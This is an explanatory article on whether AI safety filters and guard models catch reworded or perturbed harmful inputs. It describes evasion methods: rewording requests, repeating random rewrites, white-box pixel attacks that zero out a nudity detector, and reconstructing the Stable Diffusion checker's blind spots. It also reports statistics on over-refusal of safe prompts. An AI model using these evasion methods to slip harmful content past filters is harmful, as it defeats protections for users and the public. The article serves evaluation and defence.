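# Whether concept-level safety filters generalize to semantically equivalent adversarial inputs

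## What is a concept-level safety filter, and what would it mean for one to generalize?

A safety filter is a classifier that checks an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Companies that run chatbots and image generators use these filters to block material such as sexual images, weapons instructions and malicious code, usually in addition to training the model to refuse. A concept-level safety filter is meant to detect a harmful idea however it is worded or drawn, because a user whose request is blocked can rephrase it. Such a filter generalizes if it still classifies an input correctly when the input's form changes but its meaning stays the same.

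The simplest filter is a blacklist, which checks for forbidden words rather than for what a message means. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) describes the image generator Midjourney as using one. Suppose a travel company wants its chatbot to stay out of refund disputes, so it blocks every message that contains the word "refund". The list stops "I want a refund" but lets "I want my money back" through. It also stops "Lovely hotel, no refund needed", which isn't a dispute. Adding "money back" to the list would catch that phrase but still miss "please reverse the charge".

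Real filters face the same difficulty with higher stakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a recent open filter, points out that words about weapons, fraud or self-harm appear in journalism, legal analysis and victim support as well as in harmful requests.

### The main kinds of filter

One family of filters replaces the list of words with a list of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a network represents a text or image, and training arranges these lists so that similar items tend to lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

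$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain far more numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The filter stores an embedding for each forbidden concept, computes the embedding of each new input, and blocks the input if its similarity to any stored embedding is too high.

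The safety checker that came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, worked this way. Its developers did not document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues reconstructed the design of version 1.4 from the public code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to place images near their captions, turned each generated picture into an embedding. The checker compared that embedding with 17 stored concept embeddings and blacked out the picture if its similarity to any of them exceeded that concept's threshold. If the picture was close to any of three further "special care" embeddings, the checker lowered all 17 thresholds.

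The developers had published the stored concepts only as numbers. Rando and colleagues recovered the exact words for 15 of the 17 and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special-care concepts stood for children. The checker let violent pictures through because the list did not include violence. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers substituted other people. CLIP happened to place Trump's pictures near one of the stored concepts. Closeness between embeddings is sometimes a poor proxy for shared meaning.

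Liu and colleagues' Latent Guard compares the prompt, rather than the finished image, with a list of concepts. It adds a small trained layer that maps a prompt close to any listed concept the prompt contains, and an operator can add concepts to the list without retraining.

Activation probes use numbers that the monitored model has already computed. As a language model processes a text, it produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the simplest version. Take the activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$ from one layer in the middle of the model, multiply each by a learned list of weights $w$, average the results, add a learned constant $b$, and squash the total into a score between 0 and 1:

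$$s(x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probe learns its weights from texts labeled harmful or harmless. It adds almost no computation, since the model already needs its activations to answer, and Google has deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The hope is that the model represents "this is a request for an attack" in much the same way whatever the wording.

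Guard models are language models trained or prompted to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Later guard models followed the approach of Meta's Llama Guard (2023), which is instructed to classify text using a list of risk categories. Guard models have a general knowledge of language that a short list of embeddings lacks, but they are expensive to run. Kramár and colleagues note that a guard about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of every exchange.

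Some guard models learn from written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a document, the constitution, that lists restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, acquiring restricted chemicals is a restricted category, and explaining high-school chemistry is a permitted one. A language model writes training examples for each category, which are then translated and paraphrased while preserving their meaning. One classifier trained on these examples checks what users send. Another scores the model's answer token by token as it is generated and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold.

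*HaloGuard 1.0* goes further by pairing each harmful subcategory with harmless examples on the same topic and in similar vocabulary, so that intent is the main difference left to learn from. The models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) take a written policy as input at the time of use, so a developer can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts this with traditional classifiers.

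Developers also combine the families. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to screen all traffic. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, where a probe and a guard model classify them together. The screening probe can tolerate more false alarms because a flag triggers this second check rather than a refusal.

"Concept-level" describes what these filters are meant to do, but none of the designs guarantees that they do it. Training favours any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, so a filter may learn to rely on a surface feature. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that several guard models treat refusal wording as a sign of safety even when the harmful content of a response has not changed. Experiments are needed to establish whether a particular filter tracks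 a concept.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most of these filters give each input a score and block those that score above a threshold. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the filter lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. The table gives made-up counts for a filter judging 1,000 messages. Of the 100 harmful messages, 20 use wordings unlike anything in the filter's training data.

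| Message | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar wording | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Harmful, unfamiliar wording | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Harmless | 9 | 891 | 900 |

The filter lets 20 (4 + 16) of the 100 harmful messages through, a miss rate of 20%. It blocks 9 of the 900 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 1%. Its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is (76 + 4 + 891)/1,000, or 97.1%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that allowed everything would reach 90%.

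Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding false alarm rate. Developers tend to set an acceptable false alarm rate first, because harmful requests are rare and a filter that regularly interrupts ordinary users will soon be switched off. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their early test systems so that they refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of errors, in which the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss rate.

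To compare filters without committing to a threshold, researchers often report the AUC. This is the probability that a filter scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr\big[s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big]$$

If three harmful inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful input scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Ties count as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would block half of all harmless users, a filter with a high AUC can still work poorly at the threshold its operator uses.

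### The same verdict for the same meaning

The ideal behind a concept-level filter has a simple formal statement. Write $f(x)$ for the verdict on input $x$: "block" if $s(x)$ is above the threshold, "allow" otherwise. Write $E(x)$ for the set of all inputs semantically equivalent to $x$, meaning rewrites that keep its meaning and so its correct safety label. The filter is invariant to rewording if

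$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every } x' \in E(x).$$

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, state this condition for guard models that judge responses, with a finite set of paraphrases in place of $E(x)$ and a threshold of 0.5. In their example of a violation, a guard model scored two harmless refusals on opposite sides of the threshold. It gave a safety score of 0.98 to one that apologizes for being unable to answer and 0.41 to one that declines to engage in unsafe conversations. One could quibble that the second refusal hints at what the user had asked for, and deciding when two texts are equivalent is a separate problem.

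The condition requires the verdict to stay the same but allows the score to change. If the second refusal had scored 0.60, the model would have passed on this pair despite the large drop. The condition also covers *every* rewrite in $E(x)$, which is enormous and includes other languages, other registers and, for some filters, other images. One counterexample is therefore enough to refute invariance, while success on a thousand sampled paraphrases doesn't prove it and only gives some evidence of how common failures are among paraphrases of that sort.

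Invariance alone is also too weak, because a filter that allows everything satisfies the condition. Pinneri and Louizos encountered a milder form of this problem when they trained guard models to give each paraphrase the average score of its set. Verdicts flipped less often, but partly because scores had drifted towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. The filter should make $f(x')$ equal the *correct* label of $x$ for every $x'$ in $E(x)$. It also has to change its verdict when a small edit changes the meaning, as it does between "I want a refund" and "I don't want a refund".

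### Three kinds of generalization

Saying that a filter "generalizes" can mean that it works on new wordings, on new concepts, or against an adversary. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Generalizing to new wordings means recognizing a known concept in an unfamiliar form. For example, the travel company's filter, trained to detect refund requests, has to recognize "please reverse the charge" from a customer who has never thought about the filter. The relevant measure is the filter's miss rate on rewordings that people produce naturally.

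Generalizing to new concepts means handling a kind of content that the training data or the stored list left out. The Stable Diffusion checker failed to do this for violent pictures. Robustness to rewording would not have helped, because a checker that passes every violent picture is perfectly invariant on them and still fails. Latent Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard accept new entries or new policies from an operator, but handling a concept that someone has named is easier than catching a harm that nobody has yet described.

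An adversary searches the same set $E(x)$ for an input that gets through the filter. How hard this is depends on what the attacker knows about the filter, what they may change and how many attempts they can make. A filter that misses 1% of random rewrites does well in ordinary use, but an attacker who submits 300 independent random rewrites will get at least one through with probability $1 - 0.99^{300}$, about 95%. An adaptive attacker, who adjusts to the filter's responses, should need fewer attempts.

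The test data for Latent Guard separate these cases unusually well. Liu and colleagues trained on 578 concepts and held back another 145. For both sets of concepts, they created prompts that state the concept outright, prompts that use a synonym, and prompts that replace the concept with text optimized by an attack algorithm. But the algorithm targeted the image generator's text encoder, not Latent Guard, so the optimized prompts represent an attacker who ignores the filter.

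We can't answer these questions from average accuracy, because it depends on which messages the testers included. The filter in the table above is right 97.1% of the time but misses 80% of the harmful messages in unfamiliar wording. Real guard models can have a similar problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 85.3% of all prompts, but its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public collections and only 33.8% on prompts Young had newly written. The new prompts made up a tenth of the test, so they lowered its overall accuracy by only 5.7 percentage points.

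Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into the training data, which may well be true. But the new prompts introduced both new framings and new kinds of request rather than rewording the public ones, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the failure was due to wording. Kramár and colleagues report an even starker case with the simple averaging probe described earlier, which had a weighted test error of 6.18% but missed 99.13% of the harmful requests inside very long inputs.

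## How can a tester tell that two inputs mean the same thing?

Any measure of how well a filter handles rewording depends on a judgment that the rewrites mean the same as the originals. Nobody can look up whether a sentence belongs to $E(x)$, the set of equivalent rewrites. Testers generate candidate rewrites, usually with a language model, and decide which to keep. If they keep a rewrite that has become harmless, they will count a miss when the filter correctly lets it through, and if they discard one that is still harmful, they may hide a real miss.

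### Literal meaning, purpose and outcome

Two requests can share a literal meaning, a purpose (what the user wants to achieve) or an outcome (what the AI system would produce in reply). Requests that share one of these usually share the others, but not always.

A student who has left a laptop in the library might ask, "How can I get into the library after it closes?", and so might an intruder. The question has the same literal meaning in both cases, but the purpose differs. A filter that receives only this sentence has to treat both people the same way, however well it handles rewording. Cyberattacks present the same difficulty because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful requests closely resemble valuable ones from people defending their systems.

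Context can sometimes show why someone is asking a question. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A rewrite that asks the same question without mentioning the shop removes the reason to treat it as harmless. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a set of spoken questions, background sounds indicate the speaker's intent, so even an accurate transcript can lose it.

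Requests with different literal meanings can also serve the same purpose. A parent who needs a birthday cake might ask "Where can I buy a birthday cake?" or "How do I bake a birthday cake?" Even when two requests have the same meaning and purpose, their outcomes can differ. An image generator might draw a pet for "a cat" and a textbook diagram for "a specimen of *Felis catus*".

The kind of sameness that matters depends on the filter's policy. A rule against insults is mostly about the text itself, while a rule against weapons instructions is mostly about what the reply would let someone do. Two inputs with the same literal meaning can also need different labels. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the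 correct label.

### Ways of checking a rewrite

The obvious check is to ask people. Morris and colleagues did this for two attacks that tried to fool classifiers by replacing words in film and business reviews with supposed synonyms. One rewrite turned a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether each change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers had proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark, and the attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70.

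Morris and colleagues then tightened one attack's similarity and grammar requirements to better match human judgments, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of that drop probably occurred because the attack had fewer valid rewrites to try, but other researchers also found that much of the models' apparent fragility came from bad rewrites. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks they analyzed did not preserve meaning. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), Chiang traced part of the problem to methods that ignore which sense of a word a sentence uses.

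People's judgments about whether two inputs mean the same thing depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked whether two sentences are "similar" may say yes because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. Human checking is also slow. Participants in the survey for *ORFuzz* (2025), a study of needless refusals, took eight hours on average, and their judgments varied. Test sets that experts write by hand avoid some of these problems but tend to be small.

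Similarity scores take much less work. A tester can compare the embeddings of the original and the rewrite and keep pairs above some threshold. But Cui and colleagues report that "How to kill mosquitoes" and "How to kill bedbugs" score 0.77 on BERTScore, an embedding-based measure that gives unrelated prompts a score near 0. These are different questions, although a safety filter should allow both. A high score can mislead the tester when the one changed word is what makes a request harmful.

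Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that better similarity scores cannot fully solve this problem. If a distance measure always placed inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels, a tester could classify any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labeled example. Building a perfect measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, and a tester who had such a measure could use it instead of the filter.

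A stricter automatic check requires each text to entail, or imply, the other. "I want a refund for Tuesday's tour" implies "I want a refund", but the reverse is not true, so the pair fails. *D-Judge* (2026) uses this two-way test and backs it with human review. The test covers only literal meaning, so the student's and the intruder's inputs would still pass as equivalent.

Many testers now use a language model as the judge. A judge can take context into account, but its verdicts depend on its instructions. *EVOREFUSE* (2025), for instance, tells its judge that the vast majority of the items are harmless, which presumably tilts borderline cases towards "safe". A strict judge can also miss most equivalent pairs. The one Pinneri and Louizos used reached about 92% precision only at a setting that kept 6.5% of the truly equivalent pairs. A judge may also share the weakness being tested. *D-Judge*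 built a dataset of replies that have the same meaning but received different harmfulness scores from a judge model.

### Checking the outcome instead

A tester can avoid arguing about synonyms by sending the reworded prompt to the AI system and checking whether the reply or image is harmful. This is often the check closest to the purpose of a safety policy, and it can change the measured success rate a lot. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a defense with several layers, describes a test with reworded versions of 1,440 prompts designed to defeat safeguards. The first layer, which compares prompts with known attacks, let 232 through. Only 48 of those also passed the second layer, and only 20 produced a harmful result. The attack success rate would be 16.1% if every prompt that passed the first layer counted as a success, but 1.4% if only harmful results counted.

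The second layer accounts for most, but not all, of that gap. Before rewording, 6.9% of the prompts passed the second layer and 4.9% succeeded, so about 71% of those that passed succeeded. After rewording, 20 of the 48 that passed succeeded, or about 42%. The researchers suggest that the rewording may have weakened the features that made the prompts effective. That fits the numbers, though 48 is a small sample. A harmless reply also doesn't prove that the request became harmless, because the model may have refused it or lacked the ability to answer.

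Someone still has to judge whether the reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with human labels drawn from a collection of 6,642 replies to attacks, and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. Another automatic judge had already flagged every reply in the collection as harmful, which made this a harder test than a random mix, but flagged replies are the ones that testers count as successful attacks. Using more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

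These errors make attacks with many attempts look stronger than they are, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless reply. In one comparison, an attack that tries up to 10,000 times per request looked the strongest, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false positives. Even their human labels record only whether the model complied, so a reply can count as harmful when its instructions wouldn't work.

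### How bad rewrites distort a miss rate

Suppose a tester produces 1,000 rewrites of harmful requests and doesn't notice that 100 of the rewrites have become harmless. The filter allows 200 rewrites, including 90 of the harmless ones.

| Rewrite | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still harmful | 790 | 110 | 900 |
| Now harmless | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The tester, who thinks all 1,000 are harmful, reports a miss rate of 200/1,000, or 20%. The true miss rate is 110/900, or about 12%. In general, if a share $d$ of the rewrites has become harmless, the true miss rate is $m$, and the filter allows a share $a$ of the harmless ones, then

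$$\text{apparent miss rate} = (1-d)\,m + d\,a.$$

Here that is 0.9 × 0.122 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.20. A filter that is better at allowing harmless text has a larger $a$, so the formula makes it look worse. The tenth of the rewrites that became harmless make up 45% of the apparent misses. That share could be higher in a test where the attacker searches for rewrites that get through, since making a request harmless is an easy way to do that.

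Checking the allowed rewrites first makes sense. If the tester had examined only those 200 and assumed all the blocked ones were harmful, the estimate would have been 110/910, also about 12%.

A judge that misses the same things as the filter causes the opposite error. Suppose the judge correctly removes the 100 harmless rewrites but also mistakes 60 of the 110 real misses for harmless, because the mild wording that got them past the filter also misleads the judge. The tester then reports 50/840, or about 6%, which is about half the true rate. I worry more about this error than the first because it makes an unsafe filter look safe.

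### When a filter ignores a real change

A filter can also be too invariant, keeping its verdict when an edit changes the meaning. Tramèr and colleagues changed 20 pixels in an image of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, but classifiers trained to resist small pixel changes still labeled it a 3.

One classifier the researchers tested came with a certificate, a mathematical proof that its verdict could not change for any input inside a stated set. For 87% of test images, the proof guaranteed that the classifier would still give the correct original answer if an attacker changed any of the pixels by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The researchers made 100 altered images within that limit. The classifier gave the original digit for 96% of them but agreed with human readers on only 63%, because people saw a different digit in many of the altered images. On 50 images that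 a researcher altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered images with different meanings.

Pixel distance doesn't match human perception, so no single distance separates the images that mean the same thing from those that don't. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the distance from an image of a 3 to the nearest image that people read as another digit. Some other images of a 3 lie further away than $\varepsilon^*$. Training the classifier to keep its answer only within a distance smaller than $\varepsilon^*$ leaves those images unprotected, but training it to keep its answer beyond $\varepsilon^*$ forces a wrong answer on the nearby image of the other digit.

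Text has the same problem. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine programming question, but replacing "Python process" with "person" makes it a question about killing someone.

### Test sets for over-blocking

Test sets for over-blocking use pairs like this to test whether a system responds to alarming words or to their meaning. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts made by minimal edits. The researchers tested chat models rather than separate filters. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. For example, it refused to answer a question about where to buy a can of coke. The researchers blamed "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

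Newer systems do much better on this set. The guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flags 12 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (4.8%). Cui and colleagues considered XSTest too easy for the best chat models by 2024, so they built OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones on similar topics, and a panel of three models voted on which results were safe. Across 32 chat models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89).

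The labels in such a large set are bound to contain errors. The OR-Bench panel accepted 96% of safe prompts but also 16% of harmful ones. If 10% of 1,000 candidates were harmful, the panel would accept 864 safe prompts and 16 harmful ones, so 1.8% of the accepted set would be mislabeled. If half the candidates were harmful, 14% would be mislabeled.

An error rate of 1.8% across 80,000 prompts means more than 1,400 are mislabeled, and they probably aren't spread evenly. OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts than safe ones, so this subset should have a higher share of harmful prompts mislabeled as safe. Safe prompts can also be mislabeled as unsafe. When people rechecked 200 prompts labeled unsafe in *OVERT* (2025), a similar test for image generators, they found that 4.5% were safe.

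In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, and on six sets that mix harmful and harmless text. The table gives the false alarm rate on PHTest and the average F1 score on the other six sets. F1 combines the share of blocked items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the filter blocks, and a perfect score is 100.

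| Guard model | False alarm rate on PHTest | Average F1 on mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 27B | 2.0% | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard (the researchers' own) | 12.1% | 84.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8% | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 23.0% | 84.8 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 72.1% | 70.1 |

ShieldGemma has the fewest false alarms and by far the lowest F1. Lek and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every model, so some of these differences reflect where each model's scores fall relative to that threshold. Still, this kind of over-blocking remains common in 2026, even among guard models that do well on mixed sets.

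Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that widely used safety datasets of harmful prompts rely so heavily on overtly alarming words that they make models look safer than they are. A filter that matched such words could do well on these datasets without recognizing the ideas behind them, but it would fail on XSTest.

*PatchBench* (2026) tests repairs to a model's refusals, and its design would expose both faults. For each harmful prompt, a language model generates 19 variants that keep the intent, five harmless prompts with the same structure and five with the same alarming words. A system has to refuse the 19 variants and answer the ten harmless prompts, so neither a word list nor a blanket refusal can pass. The researchers inspected roughly 50 of these groups by hand before settling on the instructions for generating the rest. For most of the test, then, the claim that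 the variants mean the same thing depends on the model that wrote them.

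## What do small geometric changes test, and what do they miss?

Geometric tests avoid most of the difficulty of judging whether two inputs are equivalent, because they change an input so slightly that its meaning should clearly stay the same. A photo of a gun tilted by ten degrees is still a photo of a gun. Researchers use "geometric" for two kinds of change. Some rotate, crop or shift a picture, while others treat the input as a list of numbers and move a limited distance from it, either in the pixels or in an embedding. A classifier can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

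### Rotating and shifting a picture

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. They used three standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photos in many categories). In one test they picked the rotation and shift at random. In another they tried 775 combinations on each picture and counted the classifier as wrong if any of them caused a misclassification.

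| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | After a random change | After the worst of 775 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

Ten random attempts, rather than all 775, were enough to lower accuracy on CIFAR10 to 20.1%, and an attacker needs only the classifier's predictions to make them. Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, but this missing content doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. When the researchers added a black border so that nothing was lost, worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was even lower, at 15.4%.

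Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised worst-case accuracy to 58.9% on CIFAR10 but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random changes, then taking a majority vote over several altered copies of each picture, raised it to 82% on CIFAR10 and 56% on ImageNet.

These networks are old, but *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested newer ones, including open-CLIP and DINOv2, and concluded that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic changes. It also measured whether a shift disturbs the embedding as well as the final label. This is useful for filters because many classifiers may rely on the same embedding, which can change a lot even when a label stays the same.

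### Steps inside a norm ball

The other kind of geometric test limits how far the input may move. If $x$ is the original list of numbers and $x + \delta$ the altered one, the two usual measures of the change are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the L2 norm is straight-line distance. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$ contains every input whose distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The ball is round with the L2 norm and a cube with the L-infinity norm.

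A common choice for images is an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Each pixel has red, green and blue brightness values that run from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8/255 lets an attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A grey pixel with the values (128, 128, 128) could become (136, 120, 131) but not (137, 128, 128). People would struggle to see changes this small.

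An L2 ball limits the total change instead. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Within an L2 radius of 3, an attacker could switch nine of those values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest alone, or change every value by about 2 levels. The L-infinity ball allows only the second change.

Rotations and shifts fall far outside such balls. If a picture has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest possible L-infinity distance, yet the picture looks the same. Engstrom and colleagues found that training against small pixel changes gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR10, worst-case accuracy was 6.0% with this training and 2.8% without it. On MNIST, it was 1.2% with and 26.0% without.

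### A filter with two inputs

Suppose the travel company from earlier replaces its word list with a filter that uses a two-number embedding. The filter computes the score $s(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ and blocks any message that scores above 15. "I want a refund" has the embedding (4, 2), so its score is 20 and the filter blocks it.

For a linear filter with weights $w$ and threshold $t$, the L2 distance from a point to the boundary is the gap between score and threshold divided by the length of $w$:

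$$\text{distance} = \frac{|w \cdot x - t|}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{|20 - 15|}{\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}} = 1.$$

The nearest point on the boundary is (3.4, 1.2), in the direction opposite to the weights. The boundary is closer in the L-infinity norm, at 5/(3 + 4), or about 0.71, because an attacker can change both numbers by that full amount at once.

Suppose a tester checks every point within an L2 radius of 0.9. The filter blocks them all, so it passes the test. The table adds two more messages, with made-up positions.

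| Message | Embedding | Distance from the first message | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I want a refund" | (4, 2) | 0 | 20 | Block |
| "I don't want a refund" | (4.3, 2.4) | 0.5 | 22.5 | Block |
| "Please reverse the charge" | (1, 2) | 3 | 11 | Allow |

The filter misclassifies both new messages. The rewrite that keeps the meaning is more than three times as far away as the test reached. The message that changes the meaning is inside the ball, where the test counts an unchanged verdict as correct. Enlarging the radius to 3 wouldn't help, because a ball wide enough to cover the rewrite would include even more inputs that need a different verdict, as with the handwritten digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered.

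### Random noise and chosen noise

Even when changes stay inside a ball, the result depends on who picks them. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) added random noise to generated pictures and measured the confidence of NudeNet, a nudity detector. Confidence fell only from 0.77 to 0.68 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, then to 0.51 at 0.10 and 0.25 at 0.15. The paper calls the detector highly resilient to moderate distortions.

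If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a standard deviation of 0.05 is about 13 levels, so this noise was typically larger than an 8/255 attack would allow. It did little damage because random changes mostly cancel out. Take a linear filter with $d$ inputs whose weights are all either $+c$ or $-c$. An attacker who knows the weights can move every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, and the effects add up. If the changes are random with standard deviation $\varepsilon$, some raise the score and some lower it:

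$$\text{chosen change: } \varepsilon\, c\, d, \qquad \text{typical random change: } \varepsilon\, c\, \sqrt{d}.$$

The chosen change is $\sqrt{d}$ times as large, a factor of about 388 for an image with 150,528 values. Real detectors aren't linear, so the number is only a guide, but it explains how a detector can withstand visible noise and still fail against invisible changes. A noise test is a reasonable check on how a filter handles bad cameras and compression, but it reveals very little about how the filter handles an attacker.

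### An attack on a detector of sexual images

LAION, which published one of the largest public collections of captioned images, used a detector of sexual images to help remove about 176 million images, roughly 3% of the collection. The detector is a small four-layer network that classifies CLIP embeddings. Someone who wanted sexual images in future training data would have a reason to fool the detector.

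In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested the detector with changes of at most 8/255. Without an attack, it correctly classified 99.6% of sexual images and 98.2% of safe ones. Under a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the whole detector, it correctly classified 0% of both. The attack took 200 optimization steps per image, which is little compute.

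They also tested a weaker attacker, who knew the CLIP encoder but not the small network on top of it. This attacker is more realistic, since anyone can download CLIP. Against this attacker, the detector still caught 28.2% of the sexual images.

The researchers' remedy was to retrain the encoder so that small pixel changes no longer moved its embeddings much. Write $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ for the original encoder and $\phi$ for the new one. For each training image $x$, the method searches for the pixel change that does the most damage and then adjusts $\phi$ to reduce that damage:

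$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta) \right\|_2^2.$$

The new encoder is meant to give an altered image the same embedding that the old encoder gave the unaltered one. Training used a radius of 4/255, so the tests at 8/255 allowed changes twice as large. An encoder serves as a detector by giving each new image the label of its nearest neighbor in a small labeled collection.

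The table converts their results for the weaker attacker into error rates.

| Detector | Miss rate, no attack | False alarm rate, no attack | Miss rate, attack | False alarm rate, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 0.4% | 1.8% | 71.8% | 86.9% |
| Nearest neighbor, ordinary CLIP | 0.6% | 4.6% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbor, robust CLIP | 1.6% | 7.8% | 17.2% | 43.6% |
| LAION's detector plus robust CLIP | 0.2% | 10.4% | 9.0% | 90.7% |

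Robust training cut the miss rate under attack from 95.8% to 17.2%, but raised the false alarm rate on ordinary safe images from 4.6% to 7.8%. The last row is consistent with a rule that flags an image if either detector does, since it has the lowest miss rates in the table and the highest false alarm rate without an attack. False alarms under attack matter less here because few people want their harmless pictures blocked. All of these figures are for an attacker who didn't know the whole detector, so the 17.2% should be compared with LAION's 71.8%, not with the 100% miss rate in the white-box test.

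The gains extended beyond sexual images. In a similar test with pictures of guns, the ordinary encoder caught 9.9% of the altered pictures and the robust one caught 92.4%.

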